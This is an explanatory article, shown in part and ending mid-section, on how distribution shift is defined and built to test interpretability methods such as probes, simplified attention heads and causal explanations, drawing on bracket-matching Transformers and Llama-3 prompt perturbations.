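# How distribution shift is defined and built to test interpretability methods

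## Background: what counts as a shift, and for whom

Interpretability research studies how a trained model arrives at its outputs, mostly by examining the numbers it computes along the way. Researchers develop and check an explanation on one set of inputs, then want to rely on it for inputs they have not examined. Distribution shift is a difference between the processes that generate these two sets of inputs. Experiments can partly determine whether an explanation still holds despite such a difference, but the answer also depends on what counts as a difference, which is hard to settle for large language models.

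Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran several text collections through BERT, a language model from 2018, and read the sentences that produced the highest values for single neurons in its last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia reported historical events and began with a date, while those from novels described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of cases and coats. Across four collections, annotators counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The patterns differed partly because each collection occupied its own region of BERT's internal space, distinct enough for a simple linear classifier to tell the collections apart. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised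 researchers to test their hypotheses on more than one dataset.

BERT stayed the same throughout. A model with fixed weights computes the same function on every input, but a new set of sentences exercises a different part of that function. An explanation can be accurate for one part and wrong for another. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) expresses the hope that fully understanding a model would let researchers predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but lists detecting such failures among the significant challenges for current methods.

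### Definitions

Let X be an input and Y its correct answer. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, or how often each input occurs. P(Y | X) is the distribution of answers for a given input. If every input has exactly one correct answer, P(Y | X) is the rule that maps inputs to answers. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from a stated reference distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents, for which new United Nations documents are in-distribution.

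Covariate shift is the case in which the inputs change and the rule does not:

P_ref(X) ≠ P_test(X), while P_ref(Y | X) = P_test(Y | X).

Suppose the reference data consists of sums of two numbers below 100, and the test data of sums of two five-digit numbers. This is a covariate shift, because the questions change but addition works as before. If the test questions are instead about hours on a twelve-hour clock, and the prompt doesn't mention it, the correct answer to "9 + 5" changes from 14 to 2. Zhao (2026) calls such a change in P(Y | X) concept shift in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. A wrong answer after a covariate shift means the model has failed at the same task, but after an unannounced concept shift, a model that still does ordinary addition correctly is marked wrong, which is little evidence of how well it can add.

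Researchers use "distribution shift" and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) in different ways. Mukhoti (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*, uses "distribution shift" to mean covariate shift. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), "OOD" in most detection work refers to inputs from a class that the model never learned, and only some of that work includes covariate shift. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They distinguish four types of OOD data and ask researchers to state which shifts they consider.

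"OOD" describes where an input came from, which the input alone may not reveal. For example, the reference might be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the test data might come from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation 0.1. The average log-density under the reference is then about −1.42 for the reference's own data and about −0.92 for the test data, so the shifted data look more typical than the reference data. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, can mislead in the same way when researchers use it to gauge unfamiliarity.

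### Why training data make a poor yardstick for language models

In the textbook setting, shift is defined relative to the model's training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the in-distribution domain as every instance from the same distribution as the training set, and a perfect detector as one that outputs 0 inside that domain and 1 outside it. Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) therefore depends on the task and the training set, not on the model.

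*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for abandoning this definition for language models. Outsiders often have no access to the training data, and even someone who has the data cannot easily measure how far an input is from it, because nobody knows which input features the model uses in its predictions.

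The lack of access has practical consequences. Zhao describes the training data of a broadly trained model as a mixture,

P_pre(X) = α₁P₁(X) + … + α_M P_M(X),

of M sources P_j with weights α_j. Since the mixture is usually opaque, it is hard to say which test distributions it covers, and a model can look robust simply because a benchmark resembles something in it. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers with 619 experiments on generalisation and designed a card on which authors can record the shift they tested. Next to "covariate", "label" and "full", the card has a box for "assumed".

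Researchers can judge somewhat better whether data is out of distribution (OOD) when developers publish their training corpora. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, estimates how much its OOD images overlap in meaning with the training corpora of open models. It concludes, at 95% confidence, that the overlap is no more than 5% for at least 90% of such models. For closed models, it has to argue indirectly from that result.

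Even when overlap is low, a more serious problem remains. Distance has to be measured along some feature, and two prompts can be close in topic but far apart in spelling. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a regression on three variables in which the outcome depends only on X₁ and X₂. If the distribution of X₃ changes, the data are out-of-distribution (OOD) by definition, yet a model that gives X₃ no weight behaves exactly as before. The paper therefore defines OOD data, OOD predictions and OOD explanations separately. It defines OOD explanations by comparing how much each variable contributes to the model's predictions on old and new data.

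In a contrasting example from Zhao, the correct label is always the sign of a "core" variable, while a second, "spurious" variable agrees with the label with probability p, which varies between environments. A model that relies on the spurious variable alone has accuracy p. If p is 0.95 in training and 0.10 in use, accuracy falls from 95% to 10%, although the rule from inputs to correct labels has not changed. An input can also be wholly unlike the training data but look ordinary on the features the model uses. *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* gives the example of a cat–dog classifier that confidently mislabels an aeroplane because the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs.

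The coefficients of a small regression show which variables matter, but for a large language model, finding out what the model uses is the purpose of interpretability methods. To measure how far a test lies from the training data in terms of what the model uses, a researcher would already need the result that the test is supposed to check.

### Three references

In a study of a language model's internals, a prompt can be new relative to at least three things. The first is the model's training data. The second is the fitting data, the inputs on which the researchers trained their interpretability tool or found their explanation. They chose these inputs themselves and can inspect every one. The third is the task. The researchers write down a task function, the rule that maps the task's input variables to the correct output, and treat everything else in the prompt as a background condition that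 does not affect the correct answer. They fix a standard form of the prompt and then alter it without changing how the task should be solved. Huang and colleagues define distribution shift relative to the task.

Suppose a researcher fits a tool only on sums of the form "36 + 47 =" and then gives it the Italian prompt "Quanto fa 36 più 47?" ("How much is 36 plus 47?"). If the model was trained on a large part of the web, its training data probably includes plenty of Italian arithmetic, so the prompt is likely to be ordinary relative to that data, though without the corpus this is a guess. The prompt is certainly new relative to the fitting data, because it is in Italian and uses a word instead of the plus sign. Relative to the task, the input variables are still 36 and 47 and the task function is still addition, but a background condition has changed. Conversely, if a researcher invents a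 notation such as "SUM[36;47] ->" and fits a tool on ten thousand prompts in it, prompts in that notation are ordinary for the tool but very probably new to the model.

Papers often fail to distinguish these references, so a result about one can be mistaken for a result about another. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) locates components of a model that matter for reasoning on MATH500, then intervenes on the same components on GSM8K; both are sets of mathematics problems. The interventions carry over, and do so better than those of the baseline methods. This is good evidence about a shift relative to the fitting data, but not about whether either set of problems was new to the model, since both come from benchmarks that had been public since 2021. Whether an explanation carries over from one model to another is a separate question. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability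 in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which mechanisms in different models might correspond.

### The tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for an input. The simplest kind computes σ(Wx + b), where x is the activation, W and b are learned, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

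Probes are usually evaluated by AUC-ROC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUC-ROC depends only on how cases are ranked, it doesn't change if a shift raises every score by the same amount, although any fixed threshold for raising an alarm may become useless. AUC-ROC can also be used to compare two sets of data. Mougan and colleagues train a classifier to tell explanations of old inputs from explanations of new ones, and take an AUC near 0.5 to mean that the model being explained handles both sets the same way.

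A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, in which most of the coefficients z are zero. Researchers call these directions features (distinct from features of the input) and hope that each one corresponds to a single intelligible concept. Zhao treats these features as hypotheses that still need testing, and notes that the choice of training text biases which features the SAE finds.

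A circuit is a subset of a model's components said to carry out one behaviour. To test it, researchers can replace the activations outside the circuit with values from some baseline distribution and see whether the behaviour persists. This helps assess the circuit's faithfulness, which is how well an explanation or simplified model matches what the original model does. A circuit that is faithful on average may not be faithful under distribution shift, because it may omit a pathway that becomes active only on unusual prompts.

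In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on one input, replace part of its internal state with the value that part takes on another input, and observe how the output changes. If the output changes as their hypothesis predicts, they have evidence of what the replaced part controls. Researchers disagree about how far to trust such evidence when the replaced part is only a few directions within an activation. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that these interventions can produce illusory explanations. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under the proposed definition. They attributed the illusions observed in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method.

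### Task mechanism and model mechanism

The task mechanism is the computation by which a task should be solved. For addition, let this be the carrying rule taught in school. To add 36 and 47, one adds 6 and 7, writes down 3, carries 1, and adds the carried 1 to 3 and 4, which gives 83. A system that has memorised "36 + 47 = 83" gives the same answer. The model mechanism is the computation the model actually performs on an input, which may be carrying, recall or something else. It may also vary between inputs. For example, a model could recall common small sums but have to calculate 36,418 + 47,957.

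Correct answers on the reference distribution do not show which mechanism a model uses. Zhao gives the example of addition modulo a prime p, where the full table has p² entries. A network can reach the same training loss by memorizing its training examples or by learning the operation that produced them. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on tasks where several rules give perfect in-distribution accuracy but differ on out-of-distribution inputs.

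An interchange intervention can distinguish the two mechanisms when accuracy cannot. Suppose a researcher believes that some part of the model's state holds the carried digit. She runs the model on 36 + 47, where the carry is 1, and replaces that part with its value on 21 + 54, where the carry is 0. If the model carries and she has found the right part, the output should change from 83 to 73. A model that recalls whole sums would not be expected to output 73, since the correct answers are 83 and 75.

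The same distinction affects how to interpret a failure on the Italian prompt. Translation doesn't change the task mechanism, since carrying works the same in any language, but it may change the model mechanism. A probe for the carried digit, fitted on prompts like "36 + 47 =", might fail on the Italian version because the model no longer carries and instead retrieves a memorized answer. It might also fail because the model still carries but represents the digit along a different direction. The probe's score may be the same in both cases, so researchers must also examine the model's computation on the Italian prompts to tell them apart.

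## Models trained from scratch, so that the training data are known

Researchers can avoid unknown training data by training a model themselves. They write the program that generates the data, so they can state the training distribution exactly and check whether it contained a given test input. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) gives this as a reason for working with small models.

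*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) uses models trained from scratch to test whether a simplified copy of a model still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers often simplify a model's internal states before interpreting them, for example by plotting only the two or three directions along which the states vary most. Their interpretation then describes the simplified version, and it applies to the original model only if the two behave alike.

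### Balanced brackets

The main task was bracket matching. In a balanced string, each closing bracket matches the most recent opening bracket that is still open, so `([])` is balanced and `([)]` is not. The nesting depth at any position is the number of opening brackets so far minus closing ones. Dyck-(20,10) is the language of balanced strings with 20 types of bracket and a depth of at most 10. Friedman and colleagues sampled 200,000 such strings and trained models to predict the next bracket. They scored the models only on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. A random guess among the 20 types would be right 5% of the time.

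The models were Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A Transformer moves information between positions by means of attention. At each position i, an attention head computes a vector called a query, qᵢ, and compares it with a vector called a key, kⱼ, at every position j up to i. The weight that position i gives to position j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ),

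so the weights at each position are positive and add up to 1. The head then passes on a weighted average of information from those positions. The bracket models had two layers with one head each, and their queries and keys had 32 dimensions.

Yao and colleagues (2021) wrote down a good solution to this task by hand. In their construction, the head in layer one gives equal weight to every position and averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. After `([]` the average is 1/3, and multiplying by the three positions gives the depth, 1. The head in layer two attends to the most recent opening bracket at the same depth. In this example that is the round bracket at the start, so the next closing bracket has to be round. Friedman and colleagues found that their trained models resembled this algorithm but differed in some details. For example, the layer-one head gave extra weight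 to the first position and passed on the type of each bracket, which the depth calculation does not require.

### How the test sets differ from the training set

The structure of a sentence is its sequence of opening and closing brackets, ignoring their types. For example, `([])[]` has the structure open, open, close, close, open, close. The table shows the three kinds of test sentence for a toy language with a depth limit of 2 and `([])[]` as the only training sentence.

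| Test set | Example | Relation to the training sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | `{()}[]` | New sentence, same order of opening and closing |
| Unseen structure | `([]{})` | New order, depth still within the limit |
| Unseen depth | `([{}])` | Depth of 3, beyond the limit |

In the real experiment, Friedman and colleagues built the depth set from a language with a depth limit of 20 and kept only sentences that reached a depth of at least 10. Each test set contained 20,000 sentences.

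They took the unseen-structure test from *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which did not control for length. Length matters because longer sentences have far more possible structures. Five pairs of brackets can form 42 structures and fourteen pairs can form 2,674,440, before the depth limit excludes a few. A training set of 200,000 sentences can cover most of the short structures but hardly any of the long ones, so a new sentence with a familiar structure is almost certain to be short. The longest sentence in the seen-structure set had 30 tokens, including a start and an end marker. If a simplified model had done worse on a single large set of unseen structures, the cause might have been length alone.

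Friedman and colleagues therefore split the unseen structures into sentences of up to about 32 tokens and longer sentences. The shorter set gives a fairer comparison with the seen structures, but the match is not exact. Most very short structures occur in training, so the unseen ones in this set tend towards the upper end of the length range.

They call the seen-structure set in-distribution, but that label is questionable if the distribution is defined by the program that generated the training data. In an appendix, they drew new sentences from that program and rejected only exact repeats of training sentences. Almost all of the new sentences had unseen structures, and results on them were nearly identical to results on the long unseen-structure set. A typical new sentence from the training distribution therefore belongs with the sentences that the main experiment treats as OOD, and the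 seen-structure set is an unusually short and easy selection. Of the main test sets, only the depth set contains sentences that the program could never have produced.

### Simplified copies

Friedman and colleagues simplified the layer-two head, which finds the matching bracket, in three ways.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds directions in a collection of vectors, ordered by how much of the collection each accounts for. Friedman and colleagues applied it to the queries and keys from 1,000 training sentences, then projected all queries and keys onto the first k directions and discarded the rest. For clustering, they sorted the queries and keys from the same sentences into groups and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest group. One-hot attention needs no fitting data. It gives a weight of 1 to the position with the highest score and 0 to all others, which is close to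 what the layer-two head does on most inputs.

They used two measures to compare each copy with the original. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the attention weights P of the original with the weights Q of the copy:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σⱼ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ / Mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ Qⱼ log(Qⱼ / Mⱼ), where M = ½(P + Q).

The attention measure is 0 if the two models' attention patterns are identical and grows as they diverge. "Same prediction" is the share of cases in which both models choose the same closing bracket. A copy can distribute its attention differently and still choose the same bracket. Both measures assess how closely the copy matches the original, not how accurate it is, so a copy that repeats every mistake of the original can get a perfect score.

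The original models reached perfect accuracy on seen structures early in training and near-perfect accuracy on unseen structures later. At unseen depths they were right about 75% of the time. On seen structures, a copy that kept only four of the 32 dimensions agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time. On unseen structures the copy disagreed much more often, although the original was still almost always right. A researcher who relied on the copy would have predicted failures that did not happen. Simplifying the model by clustering produced a similar gap.

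One-hot attention was faithful on both sets of unseen structures, but at greater depths it erred in the opposite direction and was slightly more accurate than the original. On deep sentences, the original sometimes gives the correct bracket the highest weight but also gives substantial weight to others, which can make the prediction wrong. One-hot attention puts all the weight on the highest-weighted bracket. A researcher using this copy would have overestimated the model's accuracy on deep sentences, and would not have found the error by testing only on unseen structures.

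Friedman and colleagues traced the errors of the SVD copies to the way the model represents depth. The queries and keys prominently encode whether a depth is odd or even, because a bracket and its partner are always separated by an even number of positions. Finer differences in depth account for less of the variation, so they are lost when only a few directions remain. Knowing whether the depth is odd or even is enough to identify it in a sentence that never goes deeper than 2, but in a deeper sentence, depths 2 and 4 become easy to confuse. Consistent with this, the simplified heads tended to choose positions an even number of places from the correct one.

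This explanation raises the question of how much of the gap is due to novelty. Longer and deeper sentences require finer distinctions whether or not the model has seen them before, and the appendix result on ordinary new draws is consistent with this. If the four-dimensional copy also diverged from the original model on long sentences in the training set, complexity would be a better explanation than distribution shift. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification on OOD sentences as well might reduce some gaps, but that it could still drop features that account for little of the variation yet matter for the prediction. Choosing better data for the fit cannot solve the whole problem, because a gap also appears with one-hot attention, which is not fitted to any data.

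The concern also applies to newer methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, treats sparse autoencoders as another simplified stand-in for a model and warns that they may contain features and circuits the original model lacks.

### From brackets to computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on code written by people. They trained larger Transformers, with four layers of four heads each, to predict the next character in about 202,000 Java functions whose brackets were nested at most three deep. They then tested the models on Java functions with deeper nesting, and on JavaScript, PHP and Go functions with nesting no deeper than in training. The correct next character after the same text can differ between Java and PHP, so the change of language is not a pure covariate shift. The comparison still makes sense because predictions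 are judged against the original model's, although the main figures include only characters that the original model predicted correctly.

They simplified one head at a time with SVD. The simplified copies agreed with the original less often on the other languages than on Java, and the difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification (p ≤ 0.005). On more deeply nested Java they found no clear gap. One possible reason is that real code contains other clues to the next bracket, such as the surrounding words, so a slightly worse matching mechanism rarely changes the prediction.

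The gap also depended on what the model had to predict. It was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, which mostly depend on nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in other languages. This head appeared to be part of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

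A further experiment used SCAN, an artificial task in which a model translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. When the test combined the verb "jump" with other words for the first time, there was no discernible gap between the simplified copy and the original. Earlier work had found that models that pass this test represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions fitted on those verbs would suit it too. A small gap did appear when the test used longer sequences. Novelty alone is therefore a poor predictor of when a simplification will fail, and it seems to matter more whether the new inputs depend on directions that the simplification discarded.

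### Rival rules that fit the same training data

Friedman and colleagues knew which rule their models were supposed to follow and tested whether a copy preserved the behaviour. Li and colleagues' training data fit more than one rule, so they used OOD inputs to find out which rule each model had learned.

Their main task has one type of bracket. The model reads a string and answers "true" or "false". Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The two rules are:

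- Equal count: the answer is "true" if o(n) = c(n).
- Nested: the answer is "true" if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

| String | Equal count | Nested | Where it can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | true | true | Training and ID test |
| `(()(((` | false | false | Training and ID test |
| `))((()` | true | false | OOD test only |

Both rules give the same answer on every training string, and the OOD test contains only strings on which they disagree. Li and colleagues defined OOD accuracy by the nested rule, so a model that follows it scores 100% and a model that counts scores 0%. This scoring is a convention, because the training data don't determine the correct answer to `))((()`, and a model that counts has not made a mistake about anything it was taught. By the definitions above, P(Y | X) has no value under the reference distribution for inputs that never occur in it, so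 the experimenter has to supply one.

They trained 270 Transformers with one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, three levels of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 15 combinations of random seeds. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on ID strings. On OOD strings, 66 models scored exactly 0%, and about 10% of the models scored at least 90%, though only three followed the nested rule without exception. Many others scored in between.

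Eighteen models formed a cluster that Li and colleagues had not built into the data. On the OOD set, they answered "true" if a string began with an opening bracket and "false" otherwise, which gives about 55% accuracy. They cannot have used this rule on ID strings, because it fails on half of the negative examples there. All eighteen had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned the rule early in training and then learned to suppress it on ID strings but not on others. If so, an explanation could account for everything a model does on ID strings and still miss the computation that determines its answers on other strings.

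The training data did not determine which rule a model learned. No one-layer model learned the nested rule, most two-layer models leaned towards it, and three-layer models varied widely, even between random seeds. Training length also matters. Murty and colleagues had raised average accuracy for hierarchical generalisation to 80%, on tasks where earlier work reported less than 20%, by continuing to train well after in-distribution accuracy had stopped improving.

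### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each model's rule from its attention on in-distribution strings alone. They examined how much weight each head gave to each symbol when the model produced its answer. A symbol violates the nested rule if the string up to that point has more closing than opening brackets. They called a head hierarchical if its attention weights separated violating from non-violating symbols on at least 80% of the relevant strings.

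Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the OOD strings. Of all the models that scored above 50%, 68% had such a head, so a model without one could still follow the nested rule by other means. On models not used to set up the prediction, the presence of a hierarchical head gave an AUC-ROC of 0.85.

By comparison, a baseline classifier given only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay scored 0.95 on the same kind of test. Looking inside the models helped when Li and colleagues withheld every model with a certain combination of depth and weight decay. The baseline then fell to 0.54, close to chance, while the hierarchical head still scored 0.73. Someone who has already trained many similar models may learn more from their settings than from their attention patterns, but those settings help little with a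 new combination.

In a second task, Li and colleagues tested the idea on 79 Transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My cat does chase the birds that do sing" becomes "Does my cat chase the birds that do sing?" A model can produce this question by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule). The rules give different results for "My cat that doesn't purr does sleep". The linear rule gives "Doesn't my cat that purr does sleep?" and the hierarchical rule gives "Does my cat that doesn't purr sleep?" Heads that attended to the main auxiliary on ID sentences predicted that a model would follow the hierarchical rule, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76. All the models had the same architecture and settings, so differences in these cannot explain the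 result.

### Ablations

A head may predict a rule without helping to carry it out. To test this, Li and colleagues ablated the attention in the bracket models by forcing every head to give equal weight to all earlier positions. They distinguished two types of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violating symbols. Sign-matching heads attend to violating symbols if the string's last symbol is a violation, and to non-violating symbols otherwise.

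The ablation lowered OOD accuracy in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help apply the nested rule, but raised it in models with sign-matching heads. Sign-matching heads are more common in models that follow the nested rule, yet they appear to interfere with applying it. Ablating single heads, or replacing their attention with its average over the data, produced the same pattern. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point.

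Li and colleagues conclude that internal patterns can be useful for prediction even when they do not cause the behaviour. Their evidence that heads suppress the rule is narrower than this suggests, because it comes from heads classified by their behaviour on OOD strings, whereas the prediction used heads classified on ID strings. A quarter of the ID sign-matching heads switched to attending to violations on the OOD strings. When they grouped heads by ID behaviour, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy, so the heads used for the prediction were not, as a group, suppressing the rule they were used to predict.

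Ablating all attention lowered ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on OOD accuracy, and the two effects were only weakly correlated across models (ρ = 0.24). One explanation is that the models have several ways to reach the right answer on ID strings, not all of which work on OOD strings. Whatever the reason, when researchers validate a circuit, an ablation that does not lower ID accuracy is weak evidence that the ablated component is unimportant on OOD inputs.

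### What a shift should preserve and what it should break

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that a science of AI should study how training produces a model's behaviour. They also argue that an explanation should predict behaviour under controlled shifts in which "the hypothesized mechanism is preserved and competing shortcuts are broken", because an explanation checked only on the distribution that produced it can be an illusion. They cite the experiments of Li and colleagues as an example of linking internal patterns to out-of-distribution behaviour. The two papers share an author, Naomi Saphra, so the citation is not an independent endorsement.

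The OOD strings of Li and colleagues meet the second half of this standard very well, because the nested rule still applies to them but counting no longer gives the same answer. This kind of shift is meant to make models that were indistinguishable on ID inputs give different answers, whereas a researcher who introduces a misspelling or a change of language hopes that the model's answer will stay the same.

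The first half is harder to satisfy. The task mechanism still works on the OOD strings, but some heads behave differently on them, so the model mechanism may not stay the same.

Researchers can sometimes check this directly in a small model. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer Transformers on Dyck-(20,10) strings of up to 512 tokens. To create a shift, they fitted probes for nesting depth on strings of up to 64 tokens and tested them on strings of at least 128, so the long strings were new to the probes but not to the model. The correlation between predicted and true depth fell from 0.67 to 0.18. Over the same shift, the model matched distant brackets with at least 99.4% accuracy, and its layer-two head still attended almost entirely to the correct opening bracket.

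The probe failed here, but the mechanism did not change. Sharma and colleagues confirmed that attention to the correct bracket mattered in harder versions of the task, with more bracket types or greater depth. Blocking it lowered accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking attention to a randomly chosen position. Removing the depth direction from the model's activations had little effect. They could tell a failing probe from a changed mechanism because they knew what the mechanism should be and could recognise it in the attention weights. However, one model trained with a different random seed solved the task with its layer-one head instead, so they had to check each model.

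### The cost of known training data

These experiments are exact in a way that is impossible with a large language model, but only because they use small models and mostly artificial tasks. The bracket classifiers of Li and colleagues had between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters. Training all of them and a set of comparison networks of another type took about 25 hours on one graphics processor, so it was practical to train hundreds and look for correlations across them. Nobody can do the same with hundreds of large language models. Li and colleagues also expect individual heads to matter less in larger models, which would make a signal based on one head harder to find.

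Bracket matching has a known rule, and a single earlier symbol determines each answer. Sharma and colleagues note that this may favour mechanisms concentrated in one attention pattern, and that results could differ on tasks that combine several pieces of information. The Java results also give some reason not to generalise from brackets, since a shift in nesting depth made the simplified model behave differently from the original on brackets but had no measurable effect on real code. Friedman and colleagues also simplified only one component at a time, whereas interpretations of larger models often involve whole circuits, in which errors could accumulate.

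Small models are better suited to showing that something can happen than how often it does. One model whose simplified copy fails on new inputs refutes the assumption that a faithful copy stays faithful, but it does not give a failure rate for other models. One intermediate option is to keep the model small but use ordinary English, as in an experiment that adds typing errors to TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

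Even when the training data are known, researchers must still choose which property defines the shift. Friedman and colleagues could check whether any sentence, structure or depth had occurred in training, and their choice among these made most new draws from the training distribution count as OOD. If they had chosen depth alone, those draws would have been in-distribution, and the four-dimensional copy's failures on them would have counted as errors on familiar data.

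## Shift defined by the task: predicting when Llama-3 answers correctly

Researchers usually cannot inspect a large language model's training data or measure how far a prompt is from that data. Huang and colleagues therefore defined shift relative to the task mechanism when trying to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer unfamiliar prompts correctly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is an 8-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2024.

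Llama-3 answers a prompt, and a predictor gives the answer a score, which should be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Researchers fit the predictor on standard prompts for a task, then test it on altered versions of those prompts. In this section, the standard prompts are in-distribution (ID) and the altered ones are out-of-distribution (OOD).

### How the altered prompts are built

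Huang and colleagues begin with the task function, which is an algorithm for a symbolic task and a look-up table for a knowledge task. They then write a template with a gap for each input variable and generate prompts by filling the gaps. The rest of the template supplies the background conditions.

Their simplest example is PriceTag, which asks whether a price lies between two bounds. The task function is

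f(lower, upper, price) = "yes" if lower < price < upper, and "no" otherwise.

The variables are numbers from 0 to 20 with at most two decimal places. One possible prompt is "Does the following item cost between $5.00 and $10.00? Item: $7.50." The answer is yes, because 5 < 7.5 < 10. If the item costs $12.00, the answer is no. Replacing every dollar sign with a lira sign doesn't change either answer, because all the amounts are still in one currency. If only the item's price were in lira, the answer would depend on an exchange rate, and the currency sign would no longer be a background condition.

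The other four tasks follow the same scheme:

- Indirect object identification (IOI) gives a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Tom were working at the office. Tom decided to give a pen to" and asks for the name that occurs only once, here Alice.
- RAVEL asks for the country of a city. The prompt is a list of records with the fields "city" and "country", and the model has to complete the last one.
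- MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects.
- UnlearnHP instructs the model to pretend it knows nothing about the Harry Potter books, then shows it a passage from one of them and asks which book it comes from. An answer is correct if it does not reveal anything about the series.

Huang and colleagues made two altered versions of each task. The table gives Llama-3's accuracy on the standard prompts and on each altered version.

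| Task | Change to the prompt | Accuracy, ID → OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Lira signs replace dollar signs | 96 → 91 |
| PriceTag | Abbreviations and stray symbols | 96 → 80 |
| IOI | Names of Chinese poets replace common US names | 98 → 83 |
| IOI | A story with a question replaces the instruction | 98 → 71 |
| RAVEL | Field names in Japanese | 90 → 86 |
| RAVEL | Two example cities from the same country | 90 → 78 |
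| MMLU | "Alfa" to "Delta" replace the letters A to D | 65 → 60 |
| MMLU | A fifth option reads "The correct answer is A" | 65 → 55 |
| UnlearnHP | Passages of 128 words instead of 10 to 64 | 97 → 96 |
| UnlearnHP | Reworded question | 97 → 92 |

The reasoning behind the design is that a model with a systematic solution should keep answering correctly as long as the task function stays the same. If accuracy falls after an irrelevant change, the model presumably lacks such a solution for some prompts or no longer applies it.

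### Rules for choosing prompts

Huang and colleagues looked for standard prompts on which accuracy was high but not perfect, rather than sampling these changes at random. High accuracy makes it likely that the model solves the task systematically rather than by guessing. The model also has to make some errors, because nobody can test an error predictor on a model that makes none.

They also wanted the prompts to define the task explicitly, so that the model would not mistake it for another. They kept only prompts on which fewer than 10% of outputs were invalid, such as "school" where the task called for a name, and then excluded the invalid outputs from the analysis. This limits the comparison to valid outputs, but it also removes some cases in which a change of wording led the model to do a different task.

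The changes in the altered versions were chosen because they are common in stress tests of language models and led to a notable drop in accuracy. The longer UnlearnHP passages hardly meet the second criterion, since accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

Huang and colleagues describe the OOD prompts in their experiments as changing only background conditions, but one altered version of IOI replaces the names, which are input variables. Their more general definition does allow new input values. The task function covers both kinds of change, since the rule "give the name that occurs once" applies to any names.

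The definition also depends indirectly on the training data. Huang and colleagues filled the standard prompts with values that are frequent in text used to train language models. For IOI, they used about 26,000 common US names. The altered prompts therefore differ from prompts that probably resemble the training data, and a Chinese poet's name may affect the result as much by being unfamiliar as by being irrelevant to the task.

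### Counterfactual simulation

The paper's main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model still computes an intermediate result that it used when it answered standard prompts correctly. The method has four steps.

Researchers first propose a causal model of the task, a small diagram of the intermediate variables between input and output. The key variable is the answer's position ("first" or "second") for IOI and the country for RAVEL. Huang and colleagues took these diagrams from earlier interpretability research.

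Next, they collect standard prompts that Llama-3 answered correctly, which they call the verified set.

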